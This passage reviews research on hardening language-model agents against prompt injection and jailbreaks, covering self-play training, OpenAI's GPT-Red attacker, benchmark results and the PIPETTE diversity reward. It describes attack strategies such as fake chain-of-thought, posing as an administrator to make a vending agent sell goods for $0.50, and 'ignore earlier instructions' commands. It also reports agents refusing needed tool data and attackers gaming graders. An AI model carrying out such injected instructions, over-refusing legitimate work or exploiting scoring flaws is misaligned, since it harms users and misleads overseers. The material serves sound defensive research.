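In self-play, an attacker and a defender both train through reinforcement learning. Once the defender resists an attack, that attack stops earning rewards, so the attacker has to try something else. Each new attack that works gives the defender something new to learn from. Training on a fixed set of attacks, by contrast, stops improving the model once it resists all of them.

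The attacker's rewards depend on a reliable judge of whether an attack worked. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain that this held back automated attackers for prompt injection, because an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, even a reply in another language, and no single grader covers every goal. Their method automatically generates rewards to match the different goals.

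Liu and colleagues built a self-play game for jailbreaks in which one model plays both sides. It receives a seed request, half of them harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it as the attacker. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, the model can reason privately before it writes. Their basic objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big],$$

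where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's ways of choosing what to write, $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ is the defender's answer and $r$ is the defender's reward. The objective resembles the formula by Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker is now a model that learns, not a search over a set of allowed changes.

The defender gains or loses reward $r_h$ depending on whether its answer is safe, and $r_r$ depending on whether it refused when it should have.

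| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $r_h + r_r$ |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | $r_h - r_r$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-r_h - r_r$ |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | $r_h + r_r$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $r_h - r_r$ |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so it can win by provoking either a harmful answer or a needless refusal. A defender that refuses everything earns $r_h$ on average, since the $r_r$ terms cancel when half the requests are harmless, while one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones earns $r_h + r_r$. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Without the bonus, it might make every request harmful, and the defender's best response would then be to refuse everything.

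Liu and colleagues also prove that a defender in equilibrium would answer every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker would choose that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing. In an equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so the defender can't be giving unsafe answers. However, "safe" here means only that the judge scores the answer as safe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

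Their experimental results are more modest. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-14B with two versions, one trained on fixed attacks and one trained by self-play. Both versions were also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers.

| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest (disguised requests) | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
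| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, DAN jailbreak prompts | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play worked clearly better than training on fixed attacks on two of the three attack tests and equally well on the other, but it led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. The WildJailbreak result may overstate how well both trained versions resist attacks, because the seed requests came from the same collection. The paper's headline improvement of up to 95% is for undisguised harmful requests, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised harmful requests, it fell from 23.7% to 9.4%.

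The trained models also faced attackers that adapted to their answers. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before self-play and 10.8% after. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time after self-play, down from 76%. These tests compare the self-play models only with the originals, so we can't tell from them whether training on fixed attacks would have worked as well.

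Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, a small increase compared with running a full token search for each attack. When the training data left out ordinary conversations, both methods made the model's general answers worse. Its win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 22.5% with fixed attacks and to 21.0% with self-play.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, an automated attacker announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the company had used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models.

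One round of the self-play method, applied to an email agent, would run like this:

1. The training software picks a task, such as summarising unread mail, and one of several defenders.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a password, and one place to write, such as the body of a single email.
3. The attacker drafts a payload, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it.
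4. The software checks that the final payload stays within the rules, puts it in the email and lets the defender continue.
5. It scores both sides and updates their weights.

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original tool output. After a trial, it sometimes also sees everything the defender did and how probable each token was. A failed payload can then still be useful, for example if it made the desired action more likely. In tests with an untrained attacker, revising one payload over successive queries worked better than the same number of independent attempts.

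The attacker earns a reward if its payload achieves the goal, and nothing if the payload breaks the rules. The defender has to resist the payload and finish the user's task, because an email agent rewarded only for resistance could score perfectly by never opening any email.

This makes the two rewards unequal in many tasks. If the attacker were rewarded whenever the defender failed to finish, it could win by deleting the information the user needs. In some tasks where the attacker replaces an image in the search results, the rules therefore require the new image to preserve the facts needed for an answer.

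A learning attacker also exploits mistakes in the scoring. In one type of task, the defender had instructions not to use certain symbols, and the attacker found ordinary requests whose natural answer would make the grader report a violation. Training on such cases may teach the defender about the grader but little about attacks. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreak prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. Nguyen and colleagues had found many false successes of that kind.

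OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders because, in early runs with only one, it tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. In a test with nine defenders whose weights didn't change, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

During one long run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, including "fake chain-of-thought", in which the payload imitates the model's reasoning. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply forgotten old strategies while learning new ones.

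The most direct evidence for self-play comes from a smaller experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a fixed LLM, a fixed LLM that could query the defender, and one that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

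According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, the model it released. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that GPT-Red trained against. It learned from an attacker that self-play had made strong but that was no longer learning. This arrangement also keeps GPT-Red's skills out of the released model, whereas the model trained by Liu and colleagues learns to write attacks as well as resist them.

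### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those GPT-Red was trained on.

Training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the human testers when it wrote one attack without seeing the target's response, and did much better when it could query the target repeatedly. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the testers made, so they and the models may not have had equal chances to refine their attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

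GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

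### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 on several tests. The table gives attack success rates, mostly for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model.

| Attacks | Relation to training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections | Same attacker, new environments | 0.05% of attempts |
| Fake chain-of-thought | Class found by an early GPT-Red | Below 10% |
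| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Same attacker, new scenarios | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks left out of training | Harder attacks or new kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | Other attackers, replayed | 0% |
| Gray Swan attacks from 2026 | Other attackers, replayed | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

The 0.05% success rate measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI used in training. The environments were new, but GPT-Red probably used strategies that GPT-5.6 had already been trained against. The rate is also per attempt. At the same rate in the earlier email agent example, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

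Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks improved greatly. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI had already trained several models before GPT-5.6 on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, so this result mainly shows that a developer can fix a known class of attack. Wallace and colleagues date the start of this practice to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

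Attacks hidden in an agent's data are harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so the rates in real use should be lower.

Wallace and colleagues made the held-out tests harder on purpose. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each main kind of task out of training, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. The training therefore transferred to attacks the model had never seen, but its resistance to them was far below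 99.95%.

GPT-5.6's results against other attackers were mixed. It resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests, the estimated chance of a success within 15 attempts was 27.0%. The two results are compatible, because the newer attacks may be stronger and the Gray Swan test covers coding and computer use and allows several attempts. The perfect score on the older contest is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 handles newer attacks.

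### Comparisons OpenAI does not report

OpenAI does not compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Most published comparisons use earlier models such as GPT-5.1, which differ in their data, abilities and other safety training. GPT-Red probably accounts for much of the improvement on fake chain-of-thought, because the change is so large and specific. Its contribution to the other results is unknown. The small experiment with three attackers isolates the effect of self-play, but only on a smaller model and only for direct injections.

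OpenAI also does not report how GPT-Red would perform after further training against GPT-5.6. In the tests, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after each query, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. During self-play, the attacker often recovered after the defender learned to resist a strategy, so it might recover here too. Testing GPT-Red after further training would show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance was specific to one version of the attacker.

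The human attacks on GPT-5.6 in the paper are all replays, not new attempts by people who could study the model's responses. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so the results for text injections may not extend to those.

OpenAI says the training did not affect ordinary capabilities, and that the company also checked whether GPT-5.6 refuses legitimate requests. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for this.

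### Prompt injection results in late 2026

OpenAI extended the GPT-Red approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In OpenAI's indirect injection tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The different ways of counting don't explain this gap. If attempts were independent, 27.0% and 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. Astra therefore improved much more against OpenAI's own attackers than against outside attacks. Even the smaller improvement may not come from training alone, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

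The GPT-6 Astra card also improves on the tests of GPT-5.6 by including attackers that OpenAI kept out of training. These attackers supplied half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests. In another test, held-out attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test, but the fixed tests exaggerate its lead because the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models.

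*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, resisted 99.99% of direct injections in October but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which are hidden in data. If the tests are comparable, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra on indirect injections.

Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

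In the most demanding published test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of attackers against the model.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks from 2026 | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
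| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's attacker swarm | 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies. Google's swarm had over 20 times as many attempts as Gray Swan's test allows, and it only had to provoke a harmless tool call. The Gray Swan results for Astra and Opus 5 look more comparable, but the set of attacks or the safeguards may have differed.

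## Why a larger collection of attacks can train a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues compared two automated attackers and found that the more successful one produced the weaker defence in three settings out of four. A developer might still choose the more successful attacker because it breaks more tasks and so provides more material for retraining.

### Two attackers and four comparisons

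Both attackers are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). *PISmith* (2026) presents the other attacker and reports that RL-Hammer does less well on harder benchmarks, such as tasks with long documents.

He and colleagues ran each attacker for 250 steps on the same 560 pairs of user task and attacker task and kept every payload that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The two were closer against Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks (1,783 attacks) and RL-Hammer 25.18% (1,671 attacks).

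The researchers then hardened both models on each collection, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat-format markers. The others were the tree search TAP and a genetic search, each with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst case, which is the highest of the three attack success rates.

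| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the first row shows a difference of eight tasks. The other rows show differences of only one or two, and the last is in the opposite direction. Even a gap of eight tasks would arise by chance in roughly one comparison in ten if the two sets of results were independent samples. The evidence that PISmith's attacks did harm therefore comes mostly from one setting. There is stronger evidence that they didn't help, since a collection 67% larger gave Qwen3-4B an advantage of at most one task.

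The 40 tasks were also unusually easy to attack, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple static attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. These rates are therefore higher than an average over all tasks would be.

### How an attacker settles on one strategy

Both attackers learn by comparing payloads with one another. For each task, the attacker writes a group of payloads and earns a reward $r$ of 1 for each one that works and 0 for each one that fails. The training software converts the reward into an advantage,

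$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It then makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose two payloads in a group of eight claim that the user's task is already finished, and only those two work. Each of the two has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six failures has −0.58. After the update, the attacker makes this claim more often. Eventually all eight payloads make it and all eight work, so they have the same reward and their advantages are zero. The reward then no longer trains the attacker to find a second strategy. Each new task it breaks adds more rewordings of the same claim to the collection, like the redundant variants of a single seed in fuzzing.

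Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer tended to settle on one pattern that worked for many goals, though runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns. A developer could perhaps pool the attacks from several runs, but they don't train a defender on such a mixture in the paper. Damianakis and Psounis note that GPT-Red had the same problem when OpenAI trained it against only one defender.

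In June 2026, before *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues found signs that training on more attacks may weaken a defender. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of fixed templates and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the mixture. Most of the added attacks resembled one of two known templates. The success rate of one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% before training to 30.7% after it.

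That result is weaker than it sounds. The average over five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall, although two of those families use the same templates that RL-Hammer had converged on. The comparison is also with an untrained model, not one trained on the fixed templates alone, so we can't tell whether RL-Hammer's attacks caused the rise.

### Rewording can earn a reward for variety

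An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety, but the result depends on how the reward measures variety. Wen and colleagues tried several measures with RL-Hammer. One was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. If the count is case-sensitive, "Please water the plants" and "PLEASE kindly WATER THE Plants" share no words, even though they make the same request. Another was the distance between embeddings of whole payloads. Two payloads containing the same instruction are further apart on this measure if a different irrelevant question comes before the instruction in each.

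In the table, lower similarity scores mean that the measure found the payloads more varied.

| Reward for variety | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to an LLM judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Distant embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| LLM judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

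The attacker improved its score on every measure it was rewarded for. But when the researchers read the payloads, they found the same core strategy behind changes in capitalisation, changes in wording and irrelevant questions. Even the LLM judge rated the payloads with irrelevant questions as almost entirely different from one another.

PISmith uses a third measure, token-level entropy, which is high when the attacker's next token is hard to predict. An attacker that picks evenly among eight greetings gains three bits of entropy without changing its strategy. PISmith also reduces the entropy bonus to a small value, as He and colleagues point out, once the average reward in a group passes a threshold. This weakens the pressure to explore as soon as one strategy works.

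### A reward based on strategies

He and colleagues built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, to recognise a familiar strategy even when it is reworded. An LLM reads each successful payload and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector.

Many of these vectors describe the same strategy, and some describe a mixture. The method therefore looks for a small dictionary of strategies from which it can rebuild all of them. If the columns of $X$ are the vectors, the columns of $B$ the dictionary entries and $C$ the amounts of each entry, it solves

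$$\min_{B,\,C}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - BC\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert C\rVert_1.$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the vectors. The second penalises every amount that isn't zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, so each explanation is a mixture of only a few of the dictionary's 32 entries. One entry, for example, stands for payloads that claim the user's task is finished, and another for payloads that present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. A payload that does both might be a mixture of those two entries, with zero for the other 30.

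When the attacker writes a new payload, the software finds the five entries that best rebuild its explanation. A second LLM rates from 1 to 5 how completely these entries account for the payload. Rescaling the rating to run from 0 to 1 gives an explainability score $ES$. The reward for covering new ground is

$$r_{cov} = s\,(1-ES),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the payload worked and 0 if it failed. Without the factor $s$, the attacker could earn the reward by writing nonsense that no known strategy explains.

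This example uses a hypothetical group of four payloads for one task. The last column combines the advantage for success with half the advantage for coverage. These are the weights that He and colleagues use, but the column leaves out a small reward for correct formatting.

| Payload | Works | Rating | $ES$ | $r_{cov}$ | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known strategy, reworded | Yes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
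| Known strategy with a new element | Yes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| New strategy | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| New strategy | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.18 |

The reworded payload still counts as a success, but the attacker gains ten times as much from the new strategy. If all four payloads worked, each would have a success advantage of zero, but the coverage reward would still favour the new strategy. The attacker would therefore keep learning when RL-Hammer's plain reward no longer provides a training signal.

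The dictionary also has to change as the attacker learns. If it were fixed, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding successful payloads that scored below 0.5. It also keeps the older records, because otherwise the attacker could return to strategies that had been removed.

### Training on the more varied attacks

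PIPETTE-Red broke more tasks than either earlier attacker and also produced better training data. Against Qwen3-4B it broke 70.54% of the tasks and collected 8,299 attacks, and against Llama-3.1-8B it broke 41.07% and collected 2,112. After reinforcement learning on these attacks, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0% for Qwen3-4B and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. After supervised training, it was 2.5% and 5.0%. Each rate was the lowest in its setting, three to six tasks out of 40 below the better of the two earlier collections. No single gap of that size is convincing, but all four favour PIPETTE-Red's attacks.

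The choice of training method made at least as much difference as the choice of attacks. Supervised training gave the lower worst-case rate with every collection and both models. With PISmith's attacks on Qwen3-4B, it reduced the worst-case rate from 47.5% to 12.5%, a larger change than any collection produced. Part of this advantage may arise only because supervised training also made the agents less able to do anything at all.

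### What hardening costs the agent

He and colleagues measured benign utility on 97 clean tasks. The last row uses PIPETTE-Blue, their own training method.

| Attacks and training method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer, supervised | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| PISmith, supervised | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PIPETTE-Red, supervised | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| RL-Hammer, reinforcement learning | 54.64% | 29.90% |
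| PISmith, reinforcement learning | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE-Red, reinforcement learning | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE-Red, PIPETTE-Blue | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Supervised training probably lowers the agent's task performance so much because the agent only learns to copy recorded actions. Once it departs from the recording, it has no training examples of how to recover. An agent that has learned to be wary of commands may also stop when an ordinary email contains a request.

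Reinforcement learning lets the agent act for itself, but it gives the whole task a single score of 1 or 0. An agent that ignores the payload and then gives up too early gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker the user's data, even though the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

PIPETTE-Blue adds a reward for individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the payload is. The software can therefore ask the model how likely it would be to write each token $y$ under two extra instructions, one to ignore the payload ($z^+$) and one to obey it ($z^-$). With $H$ as everything the agent has read and written so far, the token's reward is

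$$r_{tok}(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid H, z^+)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid H, z^-)}.$$

Suppose the agent is choosing a recipient for an email. If the probability that it writes the user's colleague's name is 80% under the first instruction and 20% under the second, the reward for writing that name is 1.39. If the probabilities for the attacker's address are 5% and 60%, the reward for writing it is −2.48. The training software subtracts the batch average from each reward, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and gives it a weight of 0.1. The agent learns which step went wrong, but the outcome of the whole task still has the most influence on training.

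PIPETTE-Blue also trains the agent to reason before each action about whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested these parts separately on Qwen3-4B, using 420 ChatInject cases and the 97 clean tasks.

| Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks | Attack success | User tasks finished under attack | Benign utility |
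|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With reasoning | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With reasoning and token reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Most of the protection came from the attacks and the simple outcome reward. Reasoning mainly helped the agent finish its work when a payload was present, and the token reward helped most on clean tasks. The final agent completed three more clean tasks than the original, which is too few to show that hardening made it more capable and more likely means that the loss on clean tasks disappeared.

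The method also worked on larger models. The next table compares it with two other trained defences, Meta-SecAlign (Meta's version of SecAlign) and SecOPD, which teaches an agent to imitate a copy of itself that sees only clean data.

| Agent | Defence | Genetic search succeeds | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 29.90% |
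| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original training only | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 10.0% | 49.48% |

The genetic search used an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. The utility figures also depend on the set-up. In the June paper, He and colleagues measured a benign utility of 48.5% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B and 46.4% with Meta-SecAlign, on what appear to be the same 97 tasks. Meta-SecAlign thus lowered utility by 2 points in that paper and by 10 in the other.

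During the genetic search attack on Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks finished still fell from 97.5% to 90.0%. The failed cases in the June paper suggest why. He and colleagues found agents that refused to use any data from a tool, even when the user's task depended on those data. They also found the reverse problem, in which an agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

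Detectors don't change the agent's weights, but they also reduce utility. PIGuard reduced the average success of five static attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%, and benign utility stayed at 63.9%. Under attack, however, the agent finished only 33.8% of the user's tasks, compared with 44.5% without a defence, because PIGuard discards the whole tool output along with the payload. With PIPETTE, the agent finished 57.9%. PIPETTE's extra reasoning changed the time per task by less than a second in either direction.

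### Does variety explain the better defence?

He and colleagues tested their explanation by building dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks and checking how well these explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's explainability score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stayed flat or slowly fell after the first 50 steps, even as its collection of attacks grew.

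This fits the idea that the earlier attackers produced repetitive attacks, but the measure has weaknesses. An LLM assigns the scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgements. RL-Hammer easily got high variety scores from an LLM judge by adding filler. PIPETTE's grader should be harder to exploit because it receives an explanation of the strategy as well as the payload, but it also supplied PIPETTE-Red's reward. Testing on unseen attacks makes this overlap less serious, although those attacks all belonged to one family.

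The collections also differ in how often each attacker visited the tasks. At each step, PIPETTE-Red wrote six payloads for each of 12 tasks, RL-Hammer wrote 32 for each of four tasks, and PISmith wrote 16 for each of four tasks. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red therefore made 3,000 visits to the 560 tasks, and the other two made 1,000 each. More visits give an attacker more chances to break a task, and they expose the defender to more situations.

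The fairest comparison is between PIPETTE-Red and PISmith on Qwen3-4B. They broke almost the same number of tasks, 395 and 385, and their collections differ in size by only 16%. Yet after reinforcement learning, the worst case was 20.0% with PIPETTE-Red's collection and 47.5% with PISmith's. After supervised training, it was 2.5% and 12.5%. Neither collection size nor the number of broken tasks is likely to explain such large gaps. A large collection is also not harmful in itself, since PIPETTE-Red's was the largest of all.

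The June paper comes closest to isolating the reward's effect. He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without a similar dictionary reward and trained a new defender on the attacks from each block of 50 steps. From the first block to the last, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trends support the theory, but the final gap is just 5 points, and the defender from the first block without the reward was as good as the one from the last block with it.

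A decisive test would train the same model separately on equally large samples from each collection, covering the same tasks, but He and colleagues did not do this. They say they haven't established low coverage as the only cause. Evidence of this kind does exist for jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) developed the dictionary method that PIPETTE adapts. Damianakis and Psounis report that the paper also found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training data covered more skills, even when the amount of data stayed the same.

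### Other ways to seek variety

The jailbreak work also suggests why covering known strategies might help against new attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that a compact dictionary of these skills can account for attacks it was not built from. The researchers trained a model on many combinations of skills and found that it resisted unseen jailbreaks well. If new attacks mostly recombine known skills, a model trained on those skills is already partly prepared for them, though the dictionary would not cover a truly new skill.

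Earlier methods defined variety in advance. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for jailbreaks, sets up a grid with kinds of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other, then tries to find an attack for every cell. This prevents endless rewording within one cell, but it leaves out any style that nobody put on the grid. Beutel and colleagues, whose automatically generated rewards OpenAI applied to prompt injection, instead used embeddings to measure differences in attack style. This needs no list of styles, though RL-Hammer's irrelevant questions suggest that embeddings can misjudge variety.

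AutoPI, the attacker by Damianakis and Psounis, is closer to the grid because its broad strategy tries every injection technique on a published list. The researchers compared it on Qwen3.6-35B with three attackers optimised for success, giving each as many attempts as time allowed. AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, and no other attacker succeeded with more than 22. The strongest of the other three, Climbing the Hill, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but over 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority.

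With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the runner-up, PIMiner. On an embedding-based measure, which doesn't depend on the list, PIMiner's payloads were at least as varied as AutoPI's over all scenarios combined, and AutoPI led only where a standard attack had failed. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender, so their results distinguish variety from success but don't show that variety makes better training data.

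A fixed list still has one advantage over PIPETTE's dictionary: different research groups can use it to compare attackers. The dictionary can grow when an attacker finds something new, but one group's entries may not match another's.

Large developers have reached similar conclusions. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google rewards the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new techniques rather than new wordings. They also report that, after narrow training to recognise injections in tool results, early versions of a Claude model at Anthropic became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted into the conversation.

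## Transfer to kinds of mutation left out of training

The early Claude versions that Anthropic trained narrowly became more resistant in one setting and less resistant in another, so a developer has to measure how far resistance extends. The developer can train a component on some families of mutations, test it on others, and compare it with a control trained on the same number of extra examples without mutations. Without the control, the developer couldn't tell whether a gain came from the mutated attacks or just from the additional training.

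Let $s_g$ be the success rate of attacks from family $g$. The benefit of training on family $f$ is then

$$\Delta_{f\to g} = s_g(\text{control}) - s_g(\text{trained on } f).$$

This measures protection against familiar attacks when $f$ and $g$ are the same family, and transfer when they differ. Suppose training on look-alike characters cuts the success rate of look-alike attacks by 20 points. If it also cuts the success rate of invisible-character attacks by 18 points, the developer hardly needs examples of invisible characters, but if that cut is only 2 points, the developer has to collect them.

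Few of the experiments so far have this design. Lucas and colleagues came close when they trained malware detectors on one mutation and attacked them with others. HASTE reports results for each attack technique, but these don't measure transfer because its training data included every technique in the test.

### The component and the attacks in Antares-Smaug

The fullest test of this kind on text is *Antares-Smaug*, by Khan and P (2026) at Intel. They attacked Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options instead of writing text. A company might give it a customer's message and the options "positive", "neutral" and "negative", each with a short description. Laya returns a probability for each option, and software acts on the result without anyone reading the message. An attacker who writes part of the message may want a particular wrong option to win, or may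 accept any wrong answer.

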